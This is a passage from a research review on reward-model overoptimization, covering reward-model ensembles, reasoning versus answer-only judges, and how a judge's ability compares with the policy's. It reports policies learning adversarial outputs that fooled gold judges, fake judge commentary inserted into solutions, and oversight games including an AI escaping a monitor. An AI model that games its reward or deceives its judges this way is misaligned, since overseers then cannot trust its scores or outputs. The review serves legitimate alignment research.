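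Larger models did better. The 1B models began to decline almost at once, the 6.9B models held up better, and with IPO the largest model showed little or no decline. But the policy and the judge are one network here, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model was a better judge or a better writer. The scores implied by smaller models followed answer length more closely, which is a plausible mechanism on the judging side. Length can't fully explain the decline, though, because the decline remained after a correction for length. The curves also don't settle which of the two 2022 formulas is right for these methods, because a quadratic in the square root of KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

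### Several reward models in place of one

If some of a judge's mistakes are accidents of its training, several judges should make different mistakes, and combining their scores could cancel those mistakes out. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with proxy reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

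The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from the mean. If four members score one answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score another answer at 1.5, the mean ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1.5, because of a single member's score. The minimum ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1. The variance penalty also ranks the second higher, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, which lowers its combined score to 0 with a multiplier of 0.5.

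With clean labels, the researchers had trouble seeing any overoptimization under best-of-n within their range of 8.4 nats. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, it appeared, but not consistently. Of five 44M reward models trained on identical data, some overoptimized and others didn't, including the one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons.

At the end of best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44M-parameter reward models had gold scores up to 30% higher than the average single model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance prevented it. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it, with a coefficient of 0.01 compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

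Ensembles still helped when their members were larger. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the answers chosen by the variance-penalized ensemble beat those chosen by single models of the same size on 61% of prompts at 7M parameters, 58% at 44M and 74% at 1.3B. Adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four made little difference. Coste and colleagues conclude that the benefits of ensembling and of larger reward models add up, and they recommend ensembles partly because fine-tuning five copies of a model takes far less compute than pretraining a bigger one.

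### Errors that reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came to a more guarded conclusion. They used comparisons made by people to test what happens when the members of an ensemble don't share a pretrained base. At each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B), they pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also determined what sample of text each model learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

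The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point for summaries and for helpful dialogue. But they often chose different outputs in best-of-n selection. When two 3B models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. The 220M models agreed more often, at 59% and 30%.

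The same data show how much a reward model overrates the summaries it chooses. For 3B models at n = 64, the average score of the chosen summary rose by 2.21 when scored by the model that chose it, by 1.96 when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 when scored by models from other pretraining runs. The first gain is 32% larger than the last. The corresponding figures are 26% at 220M and 36% at 770M, so by this measure, making the model more than ten times as large did not reduce the overstatement. The models from other runs were trained on the same human comparisons, so their scores probably overstate the gain too.

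Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the starting policy. The ensembles use the mean score, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size of each reward model | One model | Five, same pretraining run | Five, separate pretraining runs |
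|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Five separately pretrained 770M models did about as well as one 3B model on summaries and slightly better on dialogue, with a similar number of parameters in total. Five 220M models did worse than a single 770M model on both tasks. So an ensemble can replace a larger judge, but only if its members are already fairly good. The members here were also pretrained separately, an expense that Coste and colleagues hoped to avoid. The rule for combining scores mattered little here, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

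Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, and the size of the reward model mattered a lot there. On the dialogue task with a single 220M reward model, the evaluator's score fell from 1.43 at a KL penalty of 0.1 to −0.35 at 0.025. With a 770M model, it fell from 1.83 at 0.05 to 1.51 at 0.025. With a 3B model, it peaked at 2.32 at 0.025 and fell only to 2.25 at 0.01. Gao and colleagues had also reported higher and later peaks for larger reward models, and this experiment found the same pattern with human labels. Separately pretrained ensembles reduced the decline. At 220M and the weakest penalty, the score was 1.22 with an ensemble and −0.35 with a single model, though the ensemble's score was still down from 1.75 at twice the penalty.

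The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The reinforcement learning runs showed more overoptimization when they were evaluated with PaLM 2, a general language model that had never been trained on that data. This is direct evidence for the suspicion that a gold judge related to the proxy makes the proxy look better than it is.

Some flaws in the outputs persisted with every ensemble. On the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, and raters preferred them as often as they rejected them. After training against three of the five individual 770M reward models, or against the ensemble, roughly half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original. On another task, where the judge checked summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably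 because a summary with few claims is rarely wrong.

A small calculation shows why more members can't fix this. Suppose that each member's error has variance 1 and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average over k members then has variance

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

With ρ = 0.6, five members reduce the variance to 0.68, and a million would reduce it only to 0.6. The other combining rules don't remove shared errors either. If all five members overrate lists by half a point, the minimum rises by half a point and the variance among them doesn't change. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement among judges provides information about their individual errors but not about an error they all share. Optimization makes the problem worse because once the individual errors have cancelled, only the shared ones are left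 to exploit.

Reward models in an ensemble come to share errors in two ways. Models trained on the same comparisons learn the same accidental patterns, such as a slight tendency for the preferred summary to be longer. Models with the same pretrained base also start from the same internal features, which influence what they learn from the comparisons and how they extend it to unfamiliar text. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close calls but too little about inputs far from their training data, which is where optimization moves the policy's outputs.

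This may also explain why Coste and colleagues got more favourable results. Their noise consisted of random label flips, which favour no particular feature, so different ensemble members could fit it in different ways. Their setup also counted any bias in the gold judge as true quality. Human raters who favour long answers would bias every member towards length.

### Ensembles since 2024

Much of the later work tries to make ensembles need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared 1.3B model and reached gold scores similar to those of three complete reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other variants that fine-tune a small set of extra weights for each member or average the members' parameters into one model. These methods reduce compute by sharing more of the network, but the results of Eisenstein and colleagues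 suggest that sharing is what limits an ensemble.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate of convergence for the average of an ensemble and offers this as the reason ensembles work. The argument uses a bound showing that gains carry over to the gold score if the proxy is close to it, on average, over the starting policy's outputs. Averaging can't remove the part of the difference between proxy and gold score that comes from errors common to all members.

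At a fixed total size, it isn't clear that an ensemble is the better use of parameters. Ono and colleagues compared one reward model with three smaller ones of about the same combined size, using the variance penalty. On summaries the single model won in all four settings. With a 3B policy, for example, the trained policy beat human-written summaries 90% of the time with one reward model and 82% with three. On general instructions the ensemble won, by 38% to 27% for a 1.5B policy and 47% to 42% for a 3B policy. Before any optimization, however, those two policies had already stood at 38% and 48%. The ensemble had prevented damage without producing an improvement. (Ono and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, and several of the ensemble figures come from one run each.)

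Overoptimization also occurred with a more diverse panel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4B model to solve grade-school maths problems, using four language models from different families as evaluators, one of which was the model in training. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to answering "Yes" when asked about the solution. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so one evaluator that wrongly favoured a solution could raise the average only by a limited amount, while one that gave "Yes" a very low probability could lower it a lot. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. True quality was measured as the share of correct answers, so the decline couldn't have come from a gold judge's preferences.

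## Controlled experiments: judges that answer at once and judges that reason first

The judges in the experiments so far mostly gave a score directly. A language model can instead write its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which lets a developer use more computation on each judgment without making the model larger. A judge that reasons first can count an answer's words against a stated limit or recheck a sum. Two studies from 2026 trained policies against both kinds of judge at several sizes and checked the policies with a stronger gold judge. Both found that larger judges help, but they differ on whether reasoning does. In one of them, the best results for reasoning judges came from outputs that fooled the gold judge as well as the judge used in training.

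### Answer-only judges up to 14B

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. OpenAI released this reasoning model with open weights, so the researchers could read its reasoning as well as its verdicts. It scored each answer to an instruction with a whole number from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. They did not use a Qwen3 model as the gold judge because it might have scored other Qwen3 models too highly. This improves on the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues, where the gold judge and the proxies shared an architecture.

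The researchers trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With only ten possible scores, many of the eight answers would tie, so the researchers used the judge's expected score as the reward. This weights each possible score by the probability the judge gave it. For example, a judge that puts 70% on a score of 8 and 30% on a 9 gives a reward of 8.3.

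Against answer-only judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum proxy score of 9, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell badly. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models had in 2022. But even the 14B judge, which was larger than any of the policies, did not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge and the Llama policy, and the gold score still collapsed at every strength.

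### Reasoning judges and the gold score

The reasoning judges learned in two stages. In the first, called distillation, they learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's. If the gold score is s and the judge's score is ŝ, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

so an error of one point costs about 0.01 and an error of nine points costs the whole reward. The second stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly. After distillation alone, 5 to 10% of their outputs were unusable, for example because they repeated themselves without end, and reinforcement learning reduced this to under 1%.

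With the 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold score peaked higher and then fell less than with the answer-only judge of the same size. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Measured by gold score, training against a 4B judge that reasoned worked far better than training against a 14B judge that did not.

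The researchers could not have predicted this from how well the judges agreed with the gold judge beforehand. They measured agreement on 738 held-out answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
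| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4B reasoning judge that did so well agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than the 14B answer-only judge that failed.

Several of these rows come from tests of why reasoning helped. Without distillation from the gold judge's own reasoning, reasoning judges learned only from the reward for accurate scores, and policies overoptimized against them much as they did against answer-only judges.

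gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each instruction, and the 14B answer-only judge used it both in its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics gave the judge some of the gold judge's reasoning in condensed form. They raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for a judge with no fine-tuning and slightly for the fine-tuned one, but the policy's gold score still collapsed.

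The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on gold reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Policies overoptimized most severely against the judge with the shortest reasoning. The middle version produced stronger policies, and the version with the longest reasoning produced the strongest on average.

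### What the high gold scores rewarded

Liu and colleagues then inspected about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. All of them used the same adversarial method to get undeserved high scores from a language-model judge. The researchers think the steep rise late in training probably marks when policies discovered effective strategies like this one.

Preliminary runs had already produced such outputs, so the instructions for the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, told it to check for answers crafted to win a high score and to mark them very low. The researchers then rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. The policy had never trained against gpt-oss-120b itself, only against a 4B model that had learned from it.

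The method also worked on a second judge. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. GPT-4.1 is a different model from the gold judge, sees two answers side by side and gets different prompts, and these differences might have made the deception fail. On the creative-writing part, the 8B Llama policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below only OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. It scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%. A Llama policy trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, the latter almost level with o3. Its outputs were also adversarial. The two policies that started from Qwen models did not reach this level on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so their shared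 weakness doesn't show that every judge has it.

The tests of distillation, rubrics and reasoning length still show which proxies lead to a high gold score, but part of that score was undeserved. The distilled judges plausibly copied the weaknesses of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, along with its standards. A policy that exploited a distilled judge's errors would then tend to exploit errors that the gold judge also made. Answer-only judges made more errors that the gold judge didn't share. This explanation fits the need for distillation and the benefit of longer reasoning, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

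Policies trained with reasoning judges may also have given better answers earlier in training, before the adversarial outputs took over. The gold curve can't settle whether they did, because only language models assessed the policies, apart from the researchers' own reading.

### Creative writing reverses the ranking

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov published in October 2026, reports the opposite result for reasoning. The task was to write a short story from a prompt. The gold judge was a 32B Qwen3 model that the researchers fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from *LitBench* (2025), a dataset for evaluating creative writing. In each pair, the story with more votes counted as the better one. Votes are an indirect measure of quality, and the gold judge agreed with them on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

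It then labelled about 22,000 more pairs, which were used to train proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. Answer-only proxies learned directly from the labels. Reasoning proxies were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for correct verdicts, and were given no examples of good reasoning. The policies had 0.6B to 8B parameters and were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the proxy chose the better one, and the policy trained on that comparison. The proxy judged each pair in both orders, and pairs were dropped if its two verdicts cancelled out.

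On the fixed set of story pairs, reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy that trained against the answer-only judge reached the higher gold peak. Raychev and colleagues measured gold scores as Elo ratings, the system chess uses, which they fitted to the gold judge's comparisons between policies. If two policies differ by R points, the judge should prefer the higher-rated policy's story with probability

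$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-R/400}}.$$

The table gives the peak rating with the answer-only judge minus the peak rating with the reasoning judge. A gap of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64% for the higher-rated side, and a gap of 300 points to 85%.

| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
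| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average gap is 126 points, or about a 67% chance of winning a comparison. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Each setting had one training run per kind of judge, so another run could have given a different result.

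Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained against judges that answered at once. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from the judge used in training kept climbing. Training a reasoning judge further could also make it worse to train against. A 4B reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%.

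### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Differences in how the judges were trained explain much of the disagreement. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study were trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and they failed. So did the judges that Liu and colleagues trained this way, without distillation. Liu and colleagues' judges that succeeded under the gold score had copied the gold judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues had no such reasoning to copy, because their gold judge gave only verdicts. They tried distilling Qwen3-32B's reasoning at only one judge size, 4B, where it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

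There is some independent evidence that learning from verdicts alone produces poor reasoning. A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reached a correct answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, but frequently chose the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a human expert's specific reasons a judge also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one example, each advertisement was limited to 100 characters. Both models preferred the right set of advertisements, but o3 checked their lengths, while o3-mini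 relied on a heading that described the set as within the limit.

A judge that relies on such a heading will do well on ordinary answers, where the heading's claim is usually true. But a policy in training can learn to write the heading and ignore the limit. Raychev and colleagues suggest that something similar might explain their result, but they did not test it.

Wang and colleagues found that training judges on verdicts alone made their reasons less like the experts'. They then rewarded a judge only when its verdict was right, in proportion to how well its reasons matched the experts'. With this reward, the share of expert reasons that the judge recovered rose from 25% to 37%. Policies trained against the improved judge gained 7% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. This is weak evidence of better writing, since an adversarial policy did extremely well on the same part of the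 benchmark.

The task may also matter, since reasoning may help less with stories than with instructions that have checkable requirements. *LitBench* reports that written reasoning lowered the accuracy of its trained language-model judges to 72%, while its best reward model, which wrote no reasoning, reached 78%. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues were more accurate on fixed story pairs than the judges that answered at once, and did worse only once a policy trained against them.

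The training methods also differed. GRPO used scores and had no KL penalty, while online DPO used pairwise choices and kept the policy close to its starting point. Pairwise judging is an unlikely cause, since Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with pairwise judges and again found that reasoning gave much higher gold scores. The amount of training is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues' longest runs scored at least 1.2 million answers, against fewer than 180,000 stories in the main creative-writing runs. Gold scores in the longer runs began to climb steeply only after 700 steps or more, so the creative-writing runs may have ended well before their policies could learn a comparable strategy.

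Finally, the judges that did best in each study worked the same way as the gold judge. Judges that reasoned did best under gpt-oss-120b, which also reasons, while answer-only judges did best under the 32B creative-writing judge, which answers at once. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of their original models when a policy's outputs become unusual. If so, an answer-only gold judge and an answer-only proxy might fall back on the same preferences. Neither study ran the simplest test, which would be to score the same policies with both a reasoning gold judge and an answer-only one.

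The closest thing to such a test was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues asked a larger model, Qwen3-235B, to compare stories from the policies at their peak gold scores, using 40 prompts for each judge size. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 cases with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges, or 42 of 80 overall. Given the gaps of 135 and 269 Elo points in the table, we would expect about 27 and 33. The shortfall suggests that much of the answer-only advantage is specific to that gold judge, but the sample is small and the gaps are uncertain. The larger model is also from the Qwen3 family and answered without reasoning, so it is not a fully independent check.

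### The effect of judge size

Larger answer-only judges gave better results in both studies. In the creative-writing study, a 4B-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge, so the gains continued after the judge had become larger than the policy. In a fit to all the settings, the peak rating rose by about 145 points with each doubling of an answer-only judge's size. With that gain, the policy trained with the larger judge would have roughly a 70% chance of winning a comparison against the policy trained with the smaller one.

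Reasoning judges improved less steadily. The fitted gain was 113 points per doubling, but the 8B judge led to a slightly higher peak (1,507) than the 14B judge (1,451). With only one run per judge, that difference could be chance.

These runs are better evidence of how high the policy's rating peaks than of when it peaks. With answer-only judges of 4B, 8B and 14B, the 4B policy reached its highest rating at steps 420, 460 and 430 respectively, out of about 460, so training may have ended before the rating could decline much. Liu and colleagues trained long enough for every policy with an answer-only judge to decline. Together, the studies suggest that a larger judge raises the peak and delays the decline, but that 14B parameters are not enough to prevent it.

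As in the 2022 study, larger proxies may do better partly because they share more of the gold judge's flaws. One flaw of the creative-writing judge is that it compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that a policy has started writing the same story over and over. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the gold peak opened with the same line.

### When the proxy and the gold judge share an error

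A simple model shows what a gold score can and can't detect. Let q be an output's true quality, and let

$$\text{proxy score} = q + s + a, \qquad \text{gold score} = q + s + b,$$

where s is an error that both judges make, a is the proxy's own error and b is the gold judge's own error. Suppose a policy learns a habit that lowers q by 1 and raises s by 3. Both scores rise by 2, and the experiment reports an improvement. The gap between the two scores is a − b, which doesn't contain s at all, so even a perfect match between the curves would give no warning.

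A falling gold score is therefore stronger evidence of failure than a rising one is of success. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, overoptimization is the most likely reason. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an error that both judges share. The collapse under answer-only judges up to 14B is fairly solid evidence that those judges failed. The continued rise under the 4B reasoning judge was weaker evidence of success, and the policy's outputs showed that it was misleading.

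Tasks with known answers let researchers measure true quality directly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used grade-school mathematics problems. A 4B Qwen3 policy judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones and trained on its own verdicts. It had to answer without written working, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. (Accuracy did not fall, so this is not overoptimization in the strict sense, but the higher score bought no improvement.)

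Zhou then showed the answers to other judges that had not been used in training. The table gives the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

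Larger Qwen3 judges accepted fewer wrong answers than smaller ones. But the 14B judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to about 80% of all answers, so an experimenter using it as the gold judge would have concluded that the policy had improved. A gold judge from another developer would have given the same impression, though much more weakly with Llama than with Gemma.

A reference judge can also miss damage that falls outside what it evaluates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave a judge a known bias, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. In most settings the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the proxy score kept rising while the score without the bias fell or levelled off. Some of the affected models nevertheless lost very little on Arena-Hard. Either the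 benchmark's judge missed the damage or the policies behaved better on its prompts. Either way, a developer relying on the benchmark would not have noticed the problem.

The mathematics experiments also suggest that reasoning protects a judge when it works out its own answer independently. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution before giving a verdict, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, because its working tended to follow the candidate's answer. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, even with the candidate still in view. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. When such a judge supplied the training reward, its false acceptances stayed at zero as the policy trained.

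The rule works because a mathematics problem has a final answer that the judge can compare exactly with its own. Many chatbot requests, such as writing a short story, have no such answer.

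## Controlled experiments: the judge's ability against the policy's

Developers usually improve their judges and policies together, since a better pretrained model can serve as either. If a judge's own ability determines how far a policy can fool it, improving both should reduce overoptimization. But if the capability gap (how much more able the judge is than the policy) matters instead, improving both equally would change little, and overoptimization would get worse if the policy overtook its judge.

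The experiments so far can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its lead over the policy. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly moved the peak, but they tested only two policies. In the creative-writing experiments, peaks were higher with larger judges, but giving the same policy a larger judge raises both the judge's ability and its lead.

### The case for the capability gap

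Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model has an Elo rating for each role in a given game, and the difference between the guard's rating and the opponent's gives the guard's chance of winning. They related these ratings to general ability, measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). For each role, they assumed that the game rating rises linearly with general ability over the range where ability helps.

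Language models played four games without further training. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge picks an answer after two models argue for opposite sides. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points above the first guard's. They assumed that developers would close this gap in the best number of steps, with each trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge that tossed a coin would succeed half the time.

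The outcome in these games depends on more than the gap in general ability. Suppose the guard's rating rises by $m_G$ for each point of general ability and the opponent's by $m_H$. If both models gain δ points, the guard's lead in the game changes by $(m_G - m_H)\delta$, which is zero only if the slopes are equal. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames the guard's slope was steeper, so equal progress would favour the guard. In Backdoor Code the opponent's slope was steeper. Abler opponents there were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but no better at hiding their flaws. In Debate and Wargames the opponent's rating hardly changed with general ability, so the outcome depended mostly on the guard's ability.

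Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw no reference answers and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

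The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary made to look as if it came from the judge or another participant. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the policy exploited it sooner. Because the policy hadn't changed, either the smaller capability gap or the judge's lower ability could explain this. Kenton and colleagues started every run from the same policy, so their experiments don't test whether a judge's weakness relative to the policy does any harm beyond that caused by its low ability alone.

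Their main result suggests that a policy's ability can also help its judge. They trained the policy to also act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the difference. With the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critic alone. Without a word limit, however, the critic won on almost all problems by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's bias towards length.

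### Crossing judges with policies

To separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead over the policy, an experimenter has to compare a weak judge that has a large lead with a strong judge that has a smaller one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with two policies, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of held-out grade-school math problems.

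The judges had between 0.6B and 8B parameters and came from several model families. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. It wrote no reasoning, and the reward was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty, in 12 combinations of judge and policy.

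For each combination, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. Let $F_0$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start and $F$ the share it accepted later. The fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, the 7B Qwen2.5 judge at first accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers and later about 47%, which is a little over a third of the possible increase from 16% to 100%. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

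The table also gives the judge's discrimination before training, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Policy | Judge | Discrimination | Steps until h reached 0.3 | Plateau | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.975 | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.816 | 33% → 25% |
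| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.374 | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.834 | 33% → 11% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.673 | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.989 | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.853 | 33% → 21% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.980 | 61% → 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.965 | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.654 | 61% → 59% |
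| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.414 | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.802 | 61% → 44% |

Within each family, the larger judge had a lower plateau and reduced accuracy less. But across families, size was a poor predictor. With the 0.5B policy, the three judges of 7B to 8B had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Discrimination was a better predictor, but still imperfect. The 3B Qwen2.5 judge and the 8B Llama judge started with almost the same discrimination but had plateaus of 0.82 and 0.67.

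The fooled judges mostly accepted ordinary mistakes. In one solution that the 7B Qwen2.5 judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the most common first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 answers), followed by arithmetic errors (54).

### What the crossed comparison can separate

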